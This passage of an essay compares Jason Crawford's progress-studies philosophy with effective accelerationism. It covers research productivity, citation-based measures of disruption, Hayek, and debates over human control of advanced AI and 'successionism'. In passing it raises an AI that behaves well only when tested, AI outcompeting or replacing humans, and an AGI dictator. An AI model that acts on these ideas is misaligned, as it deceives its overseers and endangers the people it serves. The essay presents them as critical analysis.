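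The case also bears on e/acc's claim that competition directs resources to whatever is useful to civilisation. Steel companies had competed for decades without making their mills safe, because the owners didn't pay for most of the injuries. A few large employers, including US Steel and DuPont, started safety programmes before the new laws, partly to avoid bad publicity, but most employers needed the laws to make them act. Although Crawford sympathises with markets, he ends the essay with an imaginary argument in which a capitalist admits to a progressive that the reformers were instrumental.

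### Has progress slowed since 1970?

Much of the movement's urgency comes from the belief that progress slowed around 1970. Economists usually measure this with total factor productivity, a rough gauge of innovation based on the growth in output that extra workers and equipment can't explain. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon estimated that US total factor productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, and at about a third of that rate from 1970 to 2014. After fifty years at the faster rate, the same labour and capital would produce about 2.5 times as much, compared with only about 1.4 times as much at the slower rate.

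Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for a cause in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They begin with a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. In the United States, this number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Growth has therefore fallen to a little over half its earlier rate (23/41). Research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often just to keep growth steady. Computer chips show the same pattern. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the mid-2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers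 as in the early 1970s.

These figures depend on measuring research output in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling that meant adding another 2,300. By the mid-2010s, a doubling meant adding a billion or more. Measured in transistors added, each researcher had become far more productive. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity in the whole economy tends to rise by steady amounts rather than steady percentages, in which case a falling growth rate needs no special explanation. Percentage growth has slowed either way, but people may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

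The cause of stagnation matters a great deal for Crawford's philosophy. He told Collier that society's attitudes to progress are one of the big causes, and he often blames regulation as well. Bloom and his co-authors point to researchers' tendency to make the easier discoveries first, which is harder to change. If they are right, growth could slow even in a country that welcomed technology. A chapter of Crawford's manifesto argues that it is far too early to call "peak ideas". Both explanations could be partly true.

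Collier used history to dispute the idea that optimism drives progress. Electrification, cars, plastics and radio mostly date from the 1880s to 1930, she said, a period of great anxiety and backlash against industry. The confidence that progress writers admire came later, in the 1950s, and she suspects that it was a result of stability rather than a cause of rapid change. A comparison of two periods can't settle whether attitudes affect progress, but it does show that progress can be fast when people are anxious.

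The movement's supporters also cite evidence from science itself, and this has turned out to be shakier. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They wanted to know how often new work makes older work obsolete, and they used later citations to find out. For a given paper, their index is

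CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score near 1 suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a score near −1 suggests that it built on that work. Park and his colleagues counted citations over each paper's first five years and found that the average score fell by 92 to 100 per cent between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field.

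In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues then reported a flaw. When a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such entries were common among older papers and became rarer. When Holst's team checked the original documents, most contained references that the database had missed.

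Suppose, for example, that every properly recorded paper scores 0.05, in every year. If 20 per cent of the early entries lack references, the early average is 0.24. If only 2 per cent of the later entries do, the later average is 0.069. The average falls by 71 per cent although science hasn't changed. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remained after they excluded the faulty entries. But the original figures of 92 to 100 per cent are no longer safe to quote, and researchers still dispute whether science has become much less disruptive.

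The estimates of research productivity don't use citations, so they don't have this problem. But their data stop in the mid-2010s, too early to show how AI is affecting research now.

### Fragile progress and two kinds of optimism

Crawford's *Progress studies as a moral imperative* (2019), published three years before e/acc began, says that progress "is not automatic or inevitable". In the dialogue with Collier, he reasoned from history that most inventive periods were brief and died out, and that the Industrial Revolution was the first to keep going and accelerate. He therefore calls progress fragile and dependent on people who drive it forward.

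Calling progress "fragile" may be too strong. Industrial growth survived two world wars and the Great Depression, and inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so no single person seems to have been essential to its invention. But both men worked in a country with patents, investors and a telegraph industry, and most societies in history had nothing of the kind. The evidence suggests that particular inventions are fairly robust once such conditions exist, but that the conditions are rare.

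Half a century of slower productivity growth is hard to reconcile with e/acc's claim that nobody can stop the acceleration. A follower of e/acc could blame regulators, as many progress writers do, but that would mean people have a good deal of control over the process. It is also somewhat ironic that e/acc invokes evolution, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea that human development moves towards a built-in goal lost much of its appeal as the evolutionary sciences matured.

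Crawford thinks that effective altruists also tend to treat progress as almost unstoppable, and believe they could at best slow it by a decade or two. If so, e/acc and its main opponents share this belief and differ over whether to welcome progress. Collier thought Crawford's view was too simple, saying that many effective altruists hope to steer technology, for example towards vaccines for neglected diseases and away from tools for making bioweapons. Crawford agreed that steering is possible and desirable, but said it is hard to know in advance which technologies will do harm.

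Crawford believes that progress depends on effort, so he separates two kinds of optimism. Descriptive optimism is a forecast that things will go well, while prescriptive optimism is a resolve to make them go well, even if the forecast is bad. The economist Paul Romer drew a similar distinction between a child waiting for presents and a child planning to build a treehouse. Crawford worries that people who confuse the two kinds will become complacent, so he prefers the word "agency" to "optimism". Pinker and the statistician Hans Rosling resisted being called optimists, and Rosling described himself as a "possibilist".

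The distinction is useful but not perfectly clean, because prescriptive optimism also involves a forecast. Crawford told Lux Capital that it includes a belief that people can probably solve their problems if they try hard enough. Someone who thought a problem was hopeless would have little reason to be resolute about it.

Expecting AI to turn out well because the universe favours intelligence would be an extreme form of descriptive optimism. Many people who adopted the e/acc label probably meant something closer to Crawford's resolve. Lonsdale, for instance, argues for hopeful stories on the assumption that the outcome depends on what people do.

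### Two uses of Hayek

Crawford told Collier that effective altruists tend to be technocratic and that the progress movement is "much more Hayekian". He meant that many people should try things and compete in a free market to find out what works. He wants the movement to run the same way. His list of worthwhile projects includes supersonic flight, longevity research and new ways of funding science, and he hopes people will take it as inspiration and not as a plan.

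Jezos and bayeslord make much the same case against central planning, and the two movements would often agree on ordinary questions, such as how hard it should be to build a nuclear power station. The movements differ over what markets are for. Crawford values markets for what they do for people, so when markets injure people he has a reason to change the rules, as legislatures did with workers' compensation. In the *Notes*, capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, and the goal is to help it grow. If a market kept growing while people's lives got worse, Crawford would consider it a failure, but e/acc's physics gives no grounds for that judgment.

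Hayek is closer to Crawford on this. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he wrote that a market order has no purpose of its own and serves the separate, often conflicting purposes of the people in it. He came nearer to e/acc in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), where he argued that customs such as private property spread because the groups that followed them outgrew others, but even there he denied that survival made a custom good.

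Crawford isn't a consistent Hayekian either, because he concluded from the history of factories that safety rarely comes from the bottom up. The US building and coal trades had more than 50,000 strikes in the last two decades of the nineteenth century. Only eleven were directly about safety, and coal miners struck at least six times against safety measures. Leaders who could see the statistics had to impose safety measures.

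Crawford is also far more confident than e/acc's founders that people can control things they don't fully understand. One type of fatalism listed in *Progress, humanism, agency* is the belief that complex systems are beyond human control, and the *Notes* comes close to that belief when it attacks planners. In *How to tame a complex system* (2026), Crawford argues that control doesn't require exact prediction. Nobody can predict the next flood, but engineers can work out how high a once-in-a-century flood would be and build the levees higher.

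His examples are mostly natural ones, such as weather, iron ore and germs on a scalpel, but Hayek was worried about societies, where companies and voters change their behaviour in response to laws. Workers' compensation is a better answer to Hayek than the levees, because legislatures decided only that injuries should cost employers more and left thousands of engineers to discover how to prevent them.

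### Using history to think about AI

Crawford's method works best when there is a close historical precedent, and AI has few. His main attempt to apply it to AI is *No silver bullet* (2026), an essay about how cities stopped burning down. Steam pumps, hydrants, telephones, sprinklers, electric light, building codes and professional fire brigades each removed part of the danger. He expects people to make AI safe in the same gradual way, and he criticises those in AI safety who dismiss any measure that couldn't withstand the most powerful AI imaginable.

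The history is persuasive about fire, but people had many centuries and many fires to learn from. Crawford's list of great city fires runs from Rome in AD 64 to Tokyo in 1923. He concedes that an AI disaster might be too catastrophic to learn from, and the history of fire isn't evidence of how likely that is. Fires also don't adapt to smoke detectors, whereas an AI system might learn to behave well only when someone is testing it. Infectious disease may be a closer precedent, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. Crawford points out that sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics have still cut deaths from infection by orders of magnitude. That is encouraging, although bacteria can't plan as an AI system might.

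Crawford told Collier that progress writers often decline to give a probability of an AI catastrophe. They prefer the term "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished known odds from situations in which nobody has a basis for calculating any. To show how badly predictions can go, Crawford cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who once suggested that people might need to build AGI sooner to protect themselves from self-replicating nanotechnology. Today far more people worry about AGI than about nanotechnology. Collier accepted that exact probabilities can give a false sense of rigour. But she objected that most arguments about AI risk concern existing technology and the next few years or decades, and that calling the risk unknowable implies that nobody can predict anything about AI progress.

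Crawford now makes predictions about AI. In *As we may vibe*, written in March 2026 after six weeks of programming with an AI agent, he expected teams of agents to do the work of a complete software firm within about a year. He based this on the steady growth in the length of tasks that AI can handle, and on his experience of building a to-do app and an arithmetic game for his daughter. He isn't contradicting himself, because forecasting software a year ahead is much easier than forecasting a catastrophe. Still, anyone who relies on such trends to predict better software should also take seriously any danger they indicate.

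Refusing to give odds doesn't justify going ahead, and neither does e/acc's claim that society is too chaotic to predict. The progress movement's evidence on AI is mostly analogies, recent trends and a general confidence in problem-solving, which is much weaker than its evidence on factories. It is still easier to check than e/acc's thermodynamic claims, because a critic can ask whether AI resembles fire in the ways that matter.

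### Disagreements over politics and morality

Crawford deliberately left politics out of his three ideas. *Progress, humanism, agency* mentions the economist Eli Dourado, who blames regulation for slow growth; a project to increase federal funding for geothermal research; and Ezra Klein, who wants growth so that there is more to redistribute to the poor. At a conference for progressives in early 2026, Crawford said the left had made a serious mistake by turning against technology and growth in the 1960s and 1970s. He also criticised the American right for fighting vaccines, cutting mRNA research, disrupting immigration and imposing tariffs.

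The movement's members agree even less about why human well-being matters. Crawford told Collier that he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He thinks there is no single total of happiness for everyone to maximise. In his view, each person has their own values, which overlap because people share a biological nature. He calls this position a kind of enlightened egoism. He thinks anyone who walked past a drowning child would be "kind of a monster", but he rejects the philosopher Peter Singer's conclusion that people have a similar duty to the distant poor. He wants to live in a world of progress, and wants the same for everyone he cares about.

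Tyler Cowen instead supports growth for the sake of people in the distant future. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he argues that their welfare should count for about as much as that of people alive today. Because growth compounds, even a slightly higher rate would eventually make an enormous number of people better off, so he thinks little except human rights should take priority over growth.

Cowen and Crawford can support the same housing reform without agreeing on how much future people matter, but the difference is harder to ignore with AI. If future people matter as much as people alive today, even a small chance of human extinction is very serious and could justify waiting for safer technology. Someone who mainly wants a good life for himself and the people he loves might accept more risk to get new medicines in time to use them.

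Crawford also leaves open whether the standard should include the well-being of animals, and the same question would arise for machines that could feel. A humanist who thinks flourishing matters because someone experiences it might have to include such machines, which would bring him closer to e/acc's lack of allegiance to biology. But he would still want to know whether the machines were living well, which he couldn't judge from how much energy they used.

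## How have progress writers distanced themselves from e/acc?

Most of the explicit criticism of e/acc from inside the progress movement comes from Jason Crawford, who wrote an essay about it in late 2023 and returned to the subject in 2025. Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison, the editors of *Works in Progress* and the founders of the Institute for Progress don't seem to have published anything comparable. Neither does Eli Dourado, whom Crawford held up as a better model than e/acc. They may have thought an online meme wasn't worth answering, or agreed with more of it than Crawford did.

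It is also hard to tell what ordinary members think. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that people might expect guests at a progress conference to be natural accelerationists, but that expectation doesn't show what the guests think of e/acc. So it would be too strong to say that the progress movement has rejected e/acc. One of its main organisers has, but several writers close to the movement welcomed e/acc or something very like it.

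### Noah Smith's version of techno-optimism

The economics blogger Noah Smith touched on the subject in October 2023, a month before Crawford. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, published on his blog Noahpinion, he endorsed Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto as an "uncompromising blast of techno-accelerationism", which he thought people needed after the gloomy 2010s. He then set out his own version of techno-optimism in more than 4,000 words.

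Smith asks anyone who claims to be optimistic about technology whether they think there is a lot of useful technology left to discover, and whether they think it will make the world better. He mostly answers yes to both, but only if people choose the right policies. He calls this view active optimism, and it resembles Crawford's prescriptive optimism. Smith values technology because it gives humanity more choices, and he wants people to have as many as possible, even if they sometimes choose things that make them unhappy. He calls this a moral intuition that he can't prove, and it is very close to Crawford's humanism and agency.

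He also disputes Andreessen's list of enemies, which includes statism, bureaucracy, monopolies and "sustainability". Public money helped produce nuclear power, the internet and the mRNA vaccines, and the transistor came from Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone monopoly. On sustainability, Smith imagines a band of people who live on fruit and learn to cook and eat the seeds too. They eat better for a while, but no new trees grow, and eventually they go hungry. His remedy is more technology, in this case learning to plant some of the seeds. The example also counts against treating growth as a goal in itself, since the band's economy would have grown until the trees died out.

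Smith didn't present any of this as a disavowal, and on one point he sounds rather like e/acc. He argues that scientists who refuse to build AI or nuclear weapons assume that society can't make good choices about them, and he blames this lack of faith for "decelerationist impulses". The critic Dave Karpf replied that Smith was really a "tech pragmatist" who hadn't yet recognised it. That may be a fair description of his policies, but Smith wanted to call himself a techno-optimist. He also applauded e/acc's most famous sympathiser, even though he shared the humanism that Crawford would later use to reject e/acc.

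### "Memes and vibes"

Crawford's first criticism, *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, appeared on his blog just after the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023. He began by explaining the backlash against effective altruism (EA). He pointed to Sam Bankman-Fried, a major funder of EA causes who had run the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed, and Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member who in his view had been willing to let the company be destroyed. He also found EA's constant attention to human extinction "exhausting", so he understood why people wanted something more cheerful. He said he loved e/acc's mood, which he thought suited builders and inventors.

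He complained that he could find little in e/acc except "memes and vibes". Anyone who wants much more technology has to answer hard questions about risk, safety and governance, he argued, partly because the public is already afraid of technology and won't accept a cavalier attitude. He also thought that a good future includes not dying in a catastrophe, so safety is part of progress, and people achieve it through good engineering and sound institutions. He called his attitude "solutionism", meaning that problems are real but people can solve them. He named Dourado in policy, Casey Handmer in energy and Ben Reinhardt in nanotechnology, among others, as serious advocates.

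Crawford was wrong when he claimed that e/acc had no philosophy, because Beff Jezos and bayeslord had published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* sixteen months earlier. In a Twitter Space from March 2023, transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the founders discussed the forces that drive life, competition and capitalism forward, and why the result is good. The *Notes* also answers Crawford's question about governance, whether or not the answer is a good one, by proposing to keep central control to a minimum and let society adapt.

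His description fits what he had probably seen. He wrote that the meme kept turning up in his social media feeds, where e/acc consisted largely of jokes and labels after people's names. The founders encouraged this impression. Jezos said in the same Twitter Space that they had set out to troll EA "a bit".

Many readers focused on the paragraphs about EA, so Crawford added notes. He said he hadn't meant to argue against EA or against concern about existential risk, and he acknowledged he might have misread the OpenAI dispute. He had also quoted a news article saying that the investor Jaan Tallinn was questioning the merits of running companies on EA principles. On a closer reading, he thought Tallinn had probably been criticising companies' attempts to govern themselves. He said none of this changed his points about e/acc.

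Other readers criticised Crawford on the same grounds. One wrote that his case against EA amounted to not liking its vibes. Another couldn't tell what he wanted people to build. A third was drawn to solutionism but asked what it was based on, and gave the example of SENS, an anti-ageing research programme that had identified seven problems and had a plan for each. The plans might fail, but they gave people some reason to think that their efforts would together achieve something. Crawford's essay had named several able people but offered no such plan.

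Crawford accepted part of this criticism. He told a reader that progress studies needed a better-defined set of values, and that so far he had only "gestured at" humanism as the basis for one. By his own account, his movement hadn't finished the philosophical work that he criticised e/acc for neglecting. He also agreed with the reader that the novelist Ayn Rand's ideas were important to progress studies, particularly her view of scientists, inventors and business leaders as heroes. He and Jezos therefore shared an idea as well as a mood, since Jezos had wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were heroes.

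A more sympathetic reader advised him to be careful about publishing such an essay at all, warning that everyone had to be for or against at that moment and that anyone who tried to add nuance would probably be sidelined. The reader also thought e/acc had started as a mass movement and was only slowly working out its principles. The reverse is closer to the truth, because the founders wrote the *Notes* in 2022 and the large audiences came in 2023. But most of those who joined in 2023 may not have read the *Notes*, so the remark may well describe their experience.

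The physicist Michael Nielsen raised a different objection in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (29 November 2023). Nielsen is close to the progress movement and had written with Collison in 2018 about science's falling returns. He disliked both e/acc's techno-capitalism and Marxism-Leninism as "totalizing" visions, which people find attractive because they are simple but which tend to work horribly in practice. So Nielsen thought e/acc had too much theory, while Crawford was saying at almost the same time that it had hardly any.

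Nielsen preferred d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive technologies in particular, because Buterin tried to balance competing aims. Crawford told a reader that he also liked Buterin's essay and generally agreed with it. In *Progress links and short notes* (2025), he announced that he would speak at a "d/acc Day" in Berkeley. Nielsen also made a criticism that is awkward for the progress movement, which says it stands for agency. He grouped the movement with EA, e/acc and d/acc as forms of technocratic capitalism, in which most people have technology done to them, however much they benefit.

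### The case for overcorrecting

Nadia Asparouhova was friendlier to e/acc in The New Atlantis in early 2024. She knew the progress movement well, and Stripe's publishing arm had published her book on open-source software. She granted that e/acc's followers could be juvenile and that their memes often overshadowed their ideas, but she thought the change of mood was long overdue because years of public criticism had left many engineers ashamed of their work.

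James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst who wrote the pro-growth book *The Conservative Futurist*, called Nadia Asparouhova's essay "wonderful" and interviewed her for his newsletter in *A Quick Q&A on the 'effective accelerationism' (e/acc) movement with ... Nadia Asparouhova*. She told him not to read too much into e/acc's slogans and to think about its political function. In her view, the public leans towards caution because technology is unfamiliar, so e/acc overcorrects towards optimism to keep society from becoming too cautious. She said this lets voters and policymakers hear both sides before they decide, instead of only the cautious one.

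Asparouhova and Crawford agree that the public is wary of technology, but they disagree about how its defenders should respond. Crawford thinks they must be careful and scrupulously honest about counterarguments, while Asparouhova thinks somebody has to be loud. Her argument resembles the case for giving each side in a trial its own partisan lawyer, and it works if the public listens to both sides and can tell advocacy from evidence.

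There is some evidence that e/acc's loudness backfired. In March 2023 the musician Grimes, who was friendly enough with e/acc to perform at its party later that year, warned the founders that they were "freaking people out" and causing people at nonprofits to panic and push for regulation. If she was right, e/acc was helping to create the caution it was supposed to offset. But this is only one person's impression, and Crawford's approach had reached a far smaller audience. In early 2025 he said that the progress movement's ideas had barely reached the mainstream.

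Asparouhova also didn't distinguish much between the two movements. When Pethokoukis asked where e/acc's principles might apply outside technology, her examples included the Institute for Progress's work on science funding, a group that helps skilled immigrants get visas, and a bill to make nuclear reactors easier to build. These are typical progress-movement causes, and the Institute for Progress is older than e/acc.

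No leading e/acc figure seems to have answered Crawford directly, but Verdon's account of why he and his friends started e/acc comes close. In *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he recalls that pessimism seemed to have spread to every organisation and much of the media. The founders decided that the best way to fight it was to engineer "a viral sort of culture of optimism". On this view, the complaint that e/acc is mostly a mood misses the point, because the founders set out to create one.

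Crawford has a different theory of how attitudes change. He told Samuel Arbesman, who interviewed him for Lux Capital, that people who build things "need a creed" that tells them what they are aiming at and how to answer objections. He thinks such ideas start in books and long essays and reach the public later through journalists, teachers and screenwriters. His model is environmentalism, which grew out of books such as William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Paul Ehrlich likewise wrote *The Population Bomb* before he discussed it on Johnny Carson's television show. Crawford expects a movement to take about ten years to reach the mainstream and two or three decades to change policy. Memes evidently spread faster, since e/acc filled a San Francisco nightclub eighteen months after Jezos announced it, but people can share a joke about "decels" without agreeing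 on what to do.

The founders also denied that they were reckless. Bayeslord wrote that e/acc had nothing against work on alignment, meaning efforts to make AI systems do what people want, and called "reliability engineering" valuable. Bayeslord just wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Taken at face value, this position differs from Crawford's mainly in tone, since he also wants safety engineering and is tired of hearing about doom.

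It may be unwise to take any agreement between e/acc and Crawford about safety at face value, because e/acc's position can depend on which version of Verdon is speaking. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a post about Verdon's argument with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, divides Verdon into several characters. One asks excellent questions. Another is civil enough to be worth debating but tends to blur the difference between himself and the first, and the writer wishes he would "fully own or disown each of his positions".

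### Progress as a force and as an end

Crawford criticised e/acc again in early 2025, when Arbesman asked him which groups outsiders might wrongly count as part of the progress movement. By then he had worked out much more of his own philosophy. *On "techno-humanism"* (2024) had explained his choice of name for it, and he had published four chapters of his manifesto.

Crawford replied that he had read e/acc's manifestos and still found it hard to understand. He said that some people just used it to cheer for technology, and he sympathised with them. But anyone who took the philosophy seriously, he said, seemed to be "reifying progress into almost an independent force in the universe" and treating that force as an end in itself. He considered this contrary to both humanism and agency, and recalled that, according to some of the founding texts, people couldn't stop the acceleration and might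 as well join it.

Crawford conflated two accusations against e/acc. The first is about facts, that e/acc thinks progress has a momentum of its own which people can't control. The second is about values, that e/acc thinks progress is good whether or not it helps anyone. Someone could hold either view without the other. Sailors treat the wind as an independent force without thinking it sacred, and someone could value the spread of intelligence for its own sake while believing, as Crawford does about progress, that it is fragile and needs constant effort.

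The accusation about values is better supported than the factual one, since Jezos and bayeslord make the growth of civilisation their goal. The factual accusation fits the earliest e/acc posts better than it fits the more cautious *Notes*. But *Notes* still recommends following the "will" of the universe, so a reader can reasonably accuse it of reification.

Large systems may also have some power of their own. Nielsen points out that forces much bigger than any individual already dominate people's lives, and that it is sometimes reasonable to say the agency lies in those systems. A shop owner in a price war, for instance, may have very little choice about what to charge. Nielsen adds that people who justify building AGI by saying China will otherwise build it first have "already ceded a lot of agency to a superhuman entity". Crawford can accept all of this, because his argument requires only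 that people acting together can change the system's rules, as American legislatures did when they made employers pay for workplace injuries.

Later in the interview he suggested that increasing human agency could be the "north star" for progress. He had in mind choices that most people lacked a few centuries ago, such as where to live, whom to marry and how many children to have. He has kept using the contrast. The notes for The Curious Task's November 2025 podcast *What Is Technohumanism?* list "agency vs. accelerationism" among the subjects he discussed.

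### Did Crawford change his mind?

Crawford criticized e/acc both for lacking a philosophy and for having the wrong one, which is a contradiction. In 2025 he avoided it by dividing e/acc's followers into cheerleaders and believers. A reader of his first essay had already described a similar split between followers who wanted AI to cure diseases and would accept some risk to get it, and followers who regarded AI as a worthy successor to humanity and didn't mind if people died out.

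The division explains the interview but doesn't justify the essay, which was about e/acc as a whole. Crawford probably learned more about e/acc. In 2023 he qualified his claim with "as far as I can tell", and in 2025 he said he had read the manifestos, though he didn't say when. His view of the mood stayed the same.

The later criticism is harder for e/acc to answer. Its followers could answer the earlier one by writing more essays, including some about safety and governance. That wouldn't answer the later one, because developing e/acc's founding ideas more rigorously would only move it further from humanism. But the later criticism applies to fewer people. Garry Tan's remark that he wants human abundance is compatible with humanism, and Crawford can hold his 2025 position and still get along with anyone who uses the label as Tan does.

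In the same interview, Crawford described effective altruism, e/acc's main opponent, as "pretty close" to the progress movement compared with mainstream culture, and he thought he knew people who belonged to both. He seems to enjoy the company of e/acc supporters more than that of effective altruists, but his own views are closer to effective altruism.

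## Should humans stay in control of advanced AI?

Crawford's complaint that e/acc treats progress as an end in itself matters most if machines come to outperform people at nearly everything. Until then, better machines mostly help people. Someone who values intelligence for its own sake can therefore usually agree with someone who values it for how it helps people, but the two might want opposite things once machines surpass people.

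### What e/acc's founders wrote about human beings

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord denied any special allegiance to biological life. They contrasted e/acc with transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology while keeping some version of them going. They thought consciousness would have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. They called this move "transduction", an engineering term for converting a signal from one form into another, and wanted people to start building the technology for it.

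They compared human-centred ethics to geocentrism, the old belief that the Sun and planets circle the Earth, and predicted that people would one day look back on both similarly. But geocentrism was a mistake about where the Earth is, and when astronomers corrected it, nobody concluded that people should care less about what happens here. A person can put human lives first without any false belief about how clever humans are compared with possible machines.

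Jezos and bayeslord also argued that human civilisation would never have appeared if every earlier species had feared "evolutionary forks" from itself. That is true, but only humans have reason to be glad of it. Neanderthals, for example, would have been right to fear modern humans, because they died out within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe.

It isn't clear from this whether the founders wanted AI to replace people. "Transduction" could mean that people survive by moving their own minds into machines, or that new minds carry on without them. Jezos and bayeslord didn't distinguish the two, and Jezos's posts on X are no clearer. Reason quotes one in which he tells rival AI builders that e/acc is "building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us", which could be read as a sincere belief or a joke.

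### What Verdon told interviewers

Guillaume Verdon has sounded more concerned about people when speaking at length under his own name. Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024) introduced him as someone who thinks AI doomers are taking humanity in the worst possible direction. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, he and Lonsdale discussed how e/acc might fit with religion and other ethical frameworks. Both hosts were friendly, and neither presented him as an advocate of human extinction.

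In December 2023, Lex Fridman asked Guillaume Verdon whether he worried that AI would replace humans (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Verdon said he had realised that people with pen and paper would never fully understand the universe, and that "letting go of a bit of agency" to machines had brought far more leverage. He said humanity might "dilute" itself with large numbers of AI workers, but people who augmented themselves with AI would become much more prosperous. He expected them to live alongside AI that had no biological basis. He did not say that he wanted AI to replace humans, or that he would mind if it did.

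Fridman then brought up Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon agreed that markets put AIs through a kind of evolution, but said that customers keep the AIs that are useful to them, much as people turned wolves into dogs. He thought people working with AI would be hard to beat and saw no clear reason why AI on its own should drive them out.

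Dogs aren't a very reassuring precedent, because they never became cleverer than their breeders. Chess is a closer parallel. For some years after computers began beating the world champion, a strong player working with a computer could beat the computer alone. The programs have since improved, and a human partner now adds little or nothing.

Verdon also argued for acceleration out of responsibility to the many future humans a larger civilisation could support. This reason doesn't appear in the *Notes*, and Crawford or Tyler Cowen could have given it too. But Verdon also told Fridman that the world would converge on whatever arrangement of matter or information grows fastest. If that arrangement contained no humans, he would have to choose between following it and protecting the future people he felt responsible for.

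Verdon's greatest fear about losing control is that a few people will control everyone else. He called the concentration of AI in a handful of companies and the government one of the biggest existential risks. He takes his remedy from quantum computing, where engineers spread information across many parts so that no single fault can destroy it. He wants AI spread widely too, down to "every kid in their mom's basement", so that nobody can seize the whole system by corrupting a few people at the top.

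When Fridman asked whether an AGI might itself become the dictator, Verdon replied that a single mind trying to perceive and control everything had never been the best arrangement. He said that even a company of 10,000 people would struggle if they all reported to one AI chief executive. Fridman responded that Verdon was mostly describing human systems. Verdon may well be right that many AIs will outcompete one, but people could still decide very little in a world of many competing AIs.

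He also refused to estimate the probability that AI will kill most or all people, saying society is too chaotic to predict. But a moment later he made a less precise forecast, that abuse of concentrated power is much more likely than the scenarios doomers describe.

### Replacement, coexistence and merger

People who use the e/acc label hold at least three views about humanity's future. Some think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans, a view known as successionism. Others think replacement is unlikely because customers will keep choosing AIs that serve them. A third group expects people to merge with machines to keep up. Verdon's interview supports the second and third views, while the *Notes* are compatible with all three.

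Successionism is older than e/acc. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), traces its recent growth to 2015, when Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. In September 2025, she attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, described humanity as a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and asked whether something else might carry it better. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel he would be "okay with it" if humans didn't survive, because the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human writing.

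Samuel thinks that e/acc amplified this movement, and she describes e/acc's founder, Verdon, as wanting advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. The *Notes* can be read that way, but Verdon's own account of the future includes people. Samuel's evidence about e/acc's famous supporters is weaker. She mentions that Garry Tan put "e/acc" in his profile and invested in Verdon's company, and that Sam Altman told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me." Altman's post reads like banter, and Tan has said that he wants human abundance. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but that doesn't prove they agree with Faggella. At least one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool.

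Coexistence and merger, which can seem like moderate alternatives, both leave open whether it would matter if AI replaced humans. Anyone who predicts that replacement is unlikely still has to answer that question in case the prediction fails. Merger covers very different futures, including one where people simply wear devices that translate foreign speech. A biologist at the New York drinks had in mind a future in which AI works out how to combine itself with people and then directs its own evolution and theirs. He expected only a select group to make it through, so for everybody else the result would be hard to tell apart from replacement.

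### Whom would a successor benefit?

Successionists often say that a more valuable species should replace humanity. Samuel asks in Vox, "But more valuable to whom?" She argues that nobody assigns value from a cosmic vantage point, so a thing can only be valuable to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves.

A successionist can answer that if the machines were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them, and that they might vastly outnumber humans and enjoy things no human brain could experience. On this view, it would be arbitrary to ignore those lives because they ran on silicon. Samuel's principle doesn't rule out counting them, since a conscious machine is also someone.

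Successionists have to show that someone would be there to benefit, rather than treat the spread of intelligence as good in itself. They also have to explain why that benefit justifies the loss to people who are already alive and haven't agreed to it. A couple may have good reasons to want children, but those reasons wouldn't entitle the children to kill them and take their house. Successors could in principle live elsewhere or alongside people, so a successionist who prefers human extinction needs a further argument for it.

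A civilisation of machines that feel nothing could still pass e/acc's physical test of success, which is a particular problem for the *Notes*. Faggella, by contrast, treats consciousness as the thing worth saving, so he would have to count such a future as a failure.

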